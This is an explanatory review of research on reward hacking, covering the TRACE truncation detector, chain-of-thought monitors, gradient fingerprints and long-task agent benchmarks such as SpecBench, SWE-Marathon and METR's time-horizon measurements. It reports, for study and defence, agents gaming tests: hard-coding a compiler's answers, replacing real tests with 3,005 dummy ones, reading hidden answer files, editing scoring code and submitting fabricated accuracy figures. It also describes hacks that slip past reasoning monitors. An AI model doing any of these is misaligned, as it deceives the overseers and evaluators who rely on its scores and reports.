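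To identify hacks, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one or used a grader without the loophole. They counted a response as hacking if it earned the reward only when the loophole was present.

The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning and judged whether it was genuine. This monitor had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for code. They compared the methods by F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. They report that TRACE achieved gains of more than 65% over the monitor in maths and more than 30% in code.

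One experiment tested a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use the hints, on problems with and without them. On maths, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 on maths when only a quarter or half of the training problems had a loophole.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss the negative-number loophole. Some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer, so the reasoning contained little for the monitor to flag. When forced to answer early, these models already gave negative numbers. The length of the reasoning didn't help identify them, because it changed in much the same way in hacking and non-hacking models.

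TRACE can also help find unknown loopholes. The researchers divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to describe the differences. The model identified the disguised problem number, but it didn't when the groups were based on the monitor's verdicts instead.

An exploit that requires reasoning should be harder for TRACE to detect, because the model earns the reward later in its reasoning. In another experiment, the hint was a calculation of up to three steps instead of a plain answer. Models took longer to learn to use it but eventually earned almost the full reward. The monitor, which reads the reasoning, caught these hacks more easily than hacks that used a plain answer, because the models had to write the calculation down. The monitor and TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short, can therefore catch different exploits.

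### False alarms on easy tasks

An honest model can also reach the answer early. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), models forced to answer at the beginning of their reasoning were already highly accurate on MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. TRACE would therefore give high scores to many honest answers on MMLU.

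Wang, Joshi and colleagues recognise this problem and say their method is for tasks that need reasoning. Multiple-choice questions are also unsuitable, because a model can guess from the options. Comparing the trained model with the original removes some false alarms, but training can make a model keep reasoning after it has reached the answer, which raises the score without any hacking. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loopholes. TRACE will also miss hacks if the original model already used the loophole, because the threshold will be too high.

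How training treats cut-off responses could also cause false alarms. If training gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in an unfinished response, an honest model may learn to state its answer early and then check it. This habit, learned because of the cap, would give the model a high TRACE score.

TRACE works by cutting a model's reasoning short, so it can't be used on a model that doesn't reason before answering. One of the smaller models learned to write "else" without any reasoning, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports the same behaviour in newer models, some of which reduced their reasoning to almost nothing while hacking in the final output.

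### When the hint is still in the prompt

A more basic objection is that TRACE shortens the reasoning but leaves the prompt unchanged. If the prompt contains the answer, a model forced to respond early can read it there. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They had a small model explain 1,000 school maths problems, with and without a private answer key, and calculated TRACE scores for the explanations. They then removed the key from the prompt and rescored the explanations that had been written with it.

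| Explanation written | Key during the test | Correct after 10% of the explanation | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | absent | 11.3% | 0.375 |
| With the key | present | 99.7% | 0.900 |
| With the key | absent | 12.6% | 0.375 |

The difference almost disappeared without the key. When the prompt included the key, the model answered 998 problems correctly before it had any explanation to read, so the high score came from the prompt rather than the explanation.

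A high TRACE score doesn't prove that the model relied on the key when it wrote the explanation, because it might have solved the problem anyway, and a low score with the key removed doesn't prove that it ignored the key. When the researchers supplied a wrong key, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.3%, and 272 of the 387 wrong answers repeated the number in the key. They recommend testing the model with the original prompt, with the key removed, and with a wrong key.

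This objection applies to some of the original TRACE results more than others. When the loophole is in the grader, the prompt contains no answer to remove. With the disguised problem numbers, honest models saw the same prompts as hacking models and still scored low, so having the answer available wasn't enough to raise the score. The code hints were labelled as the correct solution, much like the answer key, so those results are harder to interpret.

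*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test for tasks that have no grader. It compares each forced answer with the model's own final answer and records how much of the reasoning the model needs before at least four out of five forced answers match. On 50 maths problems, the median was 3% of the reasoning when the prompt contained the answer and 73% when it didn't. Easy problems gave early matches in both cases. This version also leaves the hint in the prompt, so it has the same weakness. It also takes a lot of computation, since generating five answers every 30 tokens adds about 100 answers for a 600-token response.

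### A comparison with gradients

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared TRACE with a method that calculates, for each response, how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. They sort the results into two groups, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples near the centre of each to decide which group contains the hacks.

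The gradient method had an F1 score of about 80% on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, compared with about 60% for TRACE. Early in maths training, before hacking had become common and when a warning would be most useful, TRACE reached at most 53%. The comparison slightly favours the gradient method, because it uses labelled examples and TRACE doesn't. The gradient method also requires access to the model's parameters, while TRACE needs only a way to cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer.

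The researchers then used each method to choose responses for further training, starting from a model that had partly learned to hack. The table gives accuracy on the real task, excluding answers that depended on the hint.

| | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random choice of rewarded responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Chosen with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Chosen with gradients | 37.1% | 23.3% |
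| Trained without loopholes from the start | 48.4% | 36.5% |

On code, selecting responses with TRACE made the model worse. Its accuracy on prompts containing a hint rose from 49.5% to 67.2%, which suggests that many hacks passed the filter.

A developer might instead use the TRACE score as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model would then learn to hide the exploit until the end of its reasoning, so that forced early answers would fail. They didn't test this, but if it happened, the score would be useless for detecting the remaining hacking.

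## Measuring reward hacking on long agent tasks

Most of the recent evidence about long runs comes from comparing shorter tasks with longer ones, whereas an auditor who changes the length of a run keeps the task the same. Developers now give coding agents work that would take a person days or weeks, and several studies from 2026 measure how often agents cheat on it.

Longer tasks could lead to more reward hacking for several reasons. They give an agent more chances to cheat and more time to search for an exploit. The honest work may also be harder, or may include steps that the agent can't check.

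Longer runs give an agent more chances to hack, so they are more likely to contain a hack even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat. If an agent has a 2% chance of hacking in any hour, a one-hour run has a 2% chance of containing a hack, and a 40-hour run has a 55% chance of containing at least one. Results will therefore tend to look worse on long tasks if a benchmark reports only the share of runs with a hack. Also reporting hacks per hour or per step would show whether the rate of hacking had changed.

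### Larger programs, thinner tests

*SpecBench* gives coding agents 30 programs to write, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run one set of tests, which check features one at a time. A second, hidden set combines the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might ask for all three in one query. The measure of reward hacking is

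$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{hidden pass rate}$$

The largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although the fit is loose (*R*² = 0.21).

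One agent cheated openly on the task of writing a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts selected the lookup table because it ranked attempts by their scores on the visible tests.

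Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, and the paper doesn't classify this as deliberate hacking. Because agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is close to the share of hidden tests they failed. That share would probably rise with the difficulty of the program whether or not the agents cheated.

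The visible tests also cover large programs more thinly. Tasks under 10,000 lines have an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or one test per 96 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines have 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. Adding visible tests of combined features narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task, so thin coverage can't be the only cause. *SpecBench* is good evidence that passing the visible tests means less for a large program than for a small one, but much weaker evidence that agents are more inclined to cheat on large programs.

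### A step the agent can't check

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counts cheating more directly. Thirteen models released in 2024 and 2025 worked on four kinds of task, such as analysing server logs and speeding up code. The sandbox they worked in logged every command and file access. A run counts as a hack if the log contains any of six kinds of event, including reading a file of answers, editing the scoring code and faking the output of a skipped step. A run can be a hack even if its final answer is correct.

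Thaman linked up to seven tasks in a chain, with each task needing the previous one's output. Hacking was uncommon in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. More chances to cheat can't explain the jump, because if every step carried the same chance of a hack, each added step would raise the chance of at least one hack by slightly less than the step before.

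Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one the grader checks against something hidden from the agent, such as a separate dataset. The agent can check its own work in the first four steps, for example by counting records, but at the fifth it has to submit work without knowing whether it will pass.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hidden check from that of chain length, because the check always comes fifth. Chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates, with 2.3% hacking at length five compared with 8.1% for the main tasks, so the hidden check may be only part of the explanation. The sample is also small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so 8.1% is roughly five chains out of 65. Moving the hidden check to the second step would be a better test, because if the check causes the jump in hacking, the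 jump should move with it.

### Harder work and tighter limits

Thaman also gave the models a standard and a hard version of each step. The hard versions have misleading extra files, tighter limits on time and memory, and two to ten times as much data, but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The table gives the share of runs with a hack for four of the models.

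| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. A rise as small as Claude Sonnet 4.5's could be chance on its own, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain why all 13 rose. The hard versions also add hidden checks, so difficulty may not account for the whole increase.

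*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses text games, where difficulty is easier to separate from length. The researchers planted cheats in a mock file system that agents could access, such as a file containing the answer or source code with a useful bug. Their software records a hack whenever an agent opens the answer file or uses the bug. This makes counting reliable, although an agent might open a file out of curiosity, and the standard prompts didn't forbid it.

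Five models played three games at five levels of difficulty, ten times at each level. For most models and games, hacking increased with difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the harder levels are longer, because the shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the harder levels are shorter, because Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses from six to two. Longer games therefore can't explain any increase in hacking in Wordle.

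The limit on guesses also affected only honest play, since reading files didn't use a guess. In one two-guess game, the model read the source code and noticed that the game padded short guesses with letters from the secret word. It then planned to enter a single letter and work out the rest from the feedback.

A tighter cap on episode length can therefore encourage cheating, as the 40-step cap did in the worked example. One of Thaman's runs suggests that an agent may cheat for this reason even when no one has mentioned a limit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model, but it submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. It cited "time constraints" in its reasoning, although the system prompt didn't mention any.

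### Finding an exploit takes time

In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was to find the answer file, from telling the agent where it was to encrypting it and hiding it among many folders. The harder the file was to find, the less the models hacked. Two of the five models hacked every time when they knew the location and never when they had to look for it. Longer runs might therefore lead to more hacking by giving models more time to search, but Roth and colleagues didn't vary the time available.

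Roth and colleagues had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games. Two of the five models never hacked. The other three often played several games before their first hack, and then almost always hacked again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed many of these hacks. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the agent also had less reason to stop, because it no longer had to search for the file it needed for the hack.

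Exploits in large software projects can also take many steps. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 programming tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, five times on each task, for 1,300 runs in total. A language model then scored each run for suspicion from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had tried something that looked like an exploit, and a score of at least 0.85 meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate workaround for the tests. By these measures, agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. The rate of submitted exploits ranged from zero for MiniMax M2.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

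Several exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one task, agents had to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on many servers, in another programming language. After about 25 steps, one agent judged the rewrite infeasible. The grader would restore the original tests before running them, so the agent wrote a script that would take effect after the tests were restored. The script emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones, because the task required at least 3,000 to pass. An evaluation capped at 20 steps would have missed the entire exploit.

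Attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, so a token cap low enough to prevent them would usually cut off the honest solution too. In Camera Dropbox, by contrast, the exploit took longer than the intended solution, so a short horizon could exclude it.

Desai and colleagues used agents to search the benchmark for loopholes and fixed 12 before releasing it. A later review identified 132 submitted exploits, all of which the benchmark's safeguards had caught, so none earned any reward. An evaluation based only on scores would have recorded these runs as ordinary failures. The true rate of hacking may be higher, because the review could detect only exploits that left traces.

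In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied when agents cheat during a run. Three people independently reviewed each of 456 runs from public benchmarks and marked every attempt to earn reward in a way the task didn't intend. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents often explored the files early, then did legitimate work before trying an exploit. Checking only the first part of a run would have missed much of the cheating.

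Zheng and colleagues found hacking in 69% of these runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, because they selected the runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which researchers had deliberately elicited exploits. They also didn't compare tasks of different lengths, so we can't tell from the timing whether longer tasks lead to more hacking.

### Longer tasks and longer training caps

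The difficulty of honest work is the best-supported cause, because Thaman made honest work harder while leaving the exploits in place, as did Roth and colleagues. The answer-file experiment gives fairly direct evidence that the effort of searching matters. The evidence for hidden checks is mainly the jump at the fifth step. None of these studies isolated the effect of the number of chances to cheat. Doing so would require repeating tasks of equal difficulty without letting the agent remember earlier attempts. *SpecBench* changed size, difficulty and test coverage together, and Desai and colleagues used only long tasks, so they had no shorter ones for comparison.

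All five studies tested already-trained models. None trained the same model with both a short and a long cap on episode length, so none shows that a longer cap makes a model hack more. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models that share a base model comes closest. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example responses, hacked in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. This suggests that training matters, but the two models were trained too differently to attribute the gap to any one setting.

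The exploits in *SWE-Marathon* raise a further problem for using such benchmarks to study training. They never earned reward, so training on those tasks with the same grader would not have reinforced them. The tendency to attempt them must have come from earlier training, whose caps and graders Desai and colleagues couldn't control.

### What a fixed token budget leaves out

The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that evaluations with fixed token budgets understate what models can do. If a model needs two million tokens to solve a problem, an evaluation that stops at one million records a failure.

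This is a reason to test several budgets, but it doesn't mean that runs that use more tokens do better. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by the number of tokens used. The 20% of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most passed 8.3%. An agent that is stuck tends to keep using tokens, so this comparison can't show what would happen if every agent had a larger budget.

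A larger budget could raise the rate of hacking by giving an agent more time to find an exploit, or lower it by giving the agent enough time to finish honestly. For example, reading the answer file greatly helps an agent that has two guesses at Wordle, but an agent with six has a good chance of winning without it.

*SpecBench* has the closest data on budgets and hacking. It recorded the gap between results on visible and hidden tests after each step of the search for a better program. The typical gap never disappeared, and it clearly grew in the later steps for two of the three coding agents. The largest gaps often grew too, but the typical gap stayed fairly flat under a search method that refined one program and kept the best version so far.

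These results may partly reflect how the search program chose between attempts. With more steps, it had more programs to choose from, and choosing by visible score favours programs like the compiler's lookup table. The gap could therefore grow even if the agent was no more likely to cheat on each attempt. The gap also includes all the programs that were merely incomplete.

The timings from Zheng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much reward hacking a smaller budget might miss. Stopping every hacking run at 60% of its length would have missed about half of the first attempts, and stopping at 76% would have missed about half of the first successes. These figures assume that the agents would have behaved the same way up to the cutoff, but an agent that knew it had less time might have tried an exploit sooner.

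These results don't provide a curve of hacking against token budget. To draw one, an evaluator could run the length sweep described earlier on a set of hackable tasks, with budgets of, say, one, three and ten million tokens, and count both hacks and honest solutions at each budget.

### How cheating changes METR's time horizon

How hacks are counted can matter more than the budget, as METR's time horizon shows. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve of the model's chance of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

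METR uses software and human reviewers to look for hacks before it calculates the result, and it normally counts cheating as failure. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, because a short time horizon could otherwise reflect a small token budget instead of a weak model.

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating.

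| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. When cheating on the longest tasks counts as success, few results remain to show where the model's success rate falls. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

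METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, but may understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means. Discarding the runs with cheating is fair only if cheating happens at random, and the results on harder tasks suggest that models cheat more when honest work is less likely to succeed.

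Closing the exploit and running the task again is a better way to find out what the model can do honestly. Thaman did this by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and adding stricter checks. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the success rate only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could evidently do most of those tasks without cheating. The exploits in METR's longer tasks may be harder to close, and a new run might reveal different ones.

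Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the grader in a separate environment, out of the agent's reach, would remove the exploit in 82–95% of affected tasks for four of their seven categories, including reading hidden answers and altering trusted files. This would not fix graders whose checks are too weak to reject bad work.

METR extended its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models design evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should make high estimates less sensitive to a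 few results, but METR still has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. Human scoring leaves no automatic grader to exploit, although a model could still produce work that only looks good to a reviewer.

### What an evaluation report should state

The same set of runs can produce very different results. For example, an agent might make 100 attempts at a group of tasks, solving 40 honestly, passing 20 by hacking, finishing 15 with a wrong result, and reaching the cap on the other 25.

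| Treatment of hacks | Treatment of timeouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 60% |
| Failure | Failure | 40% |
| Discard | Failure | 50% |
| Failure | Discard | 53% |
| Discard | Discard | 73% |

The hack rate also depends on the denominator. It is 20% of all runs, 27% of the runs that finished and 33% of the runs that passed. To let readers compare evaluations, a report should therefore state:

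- **The cap.** This includes the limit on steps, turns or time, what counts as a step, and whether the agent knows how much remains. Desai and colleagues allowed two to ten hours per task but didn't tell the agents the limit, which may have affected how they planned their work.
- **The token budget and the agent software.** The report should say whether the budget counts text that the software sends to the model repeatedly. In *SWE-Marathon*, text written by the models made up only about 0.5% of all tokens. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run with one agent program and 4.8 million with another, so the same budget would have restricted it much more under the second.
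- **The treatment of timeouts.** An evaluator can count them as failures, leave them out, or grade whatever the agent had produced. Thaman counted any task that took more than 15 minutes as a failure.
- **The treatment of hacks.** Readers need the definition of a hack, the method of detection, and the results with hacks counted as successes and as failures. The report should also separate attempts from exploits that earned reward. The 13.8% rate of attempts in *SWE-Marathon* and its zero rate of rewarded exploits describe the same runs.
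- **The number of runs that reached the cap.** This should be broken down by task length, because long tasks are more likely to run out of time. Of 526 failed runs that Desai and colleagues classified by cause, 31% were timeouts.

The number of runs that reach the cap without a hack limits what we can conclude from the hack rate. In the invented example, 20 runs contained a hack and 25 reached the cap without one. With a longer cap, anywhere from 20 to 45 runs could have contained a hack, even if the runs that finished had stayed the same.
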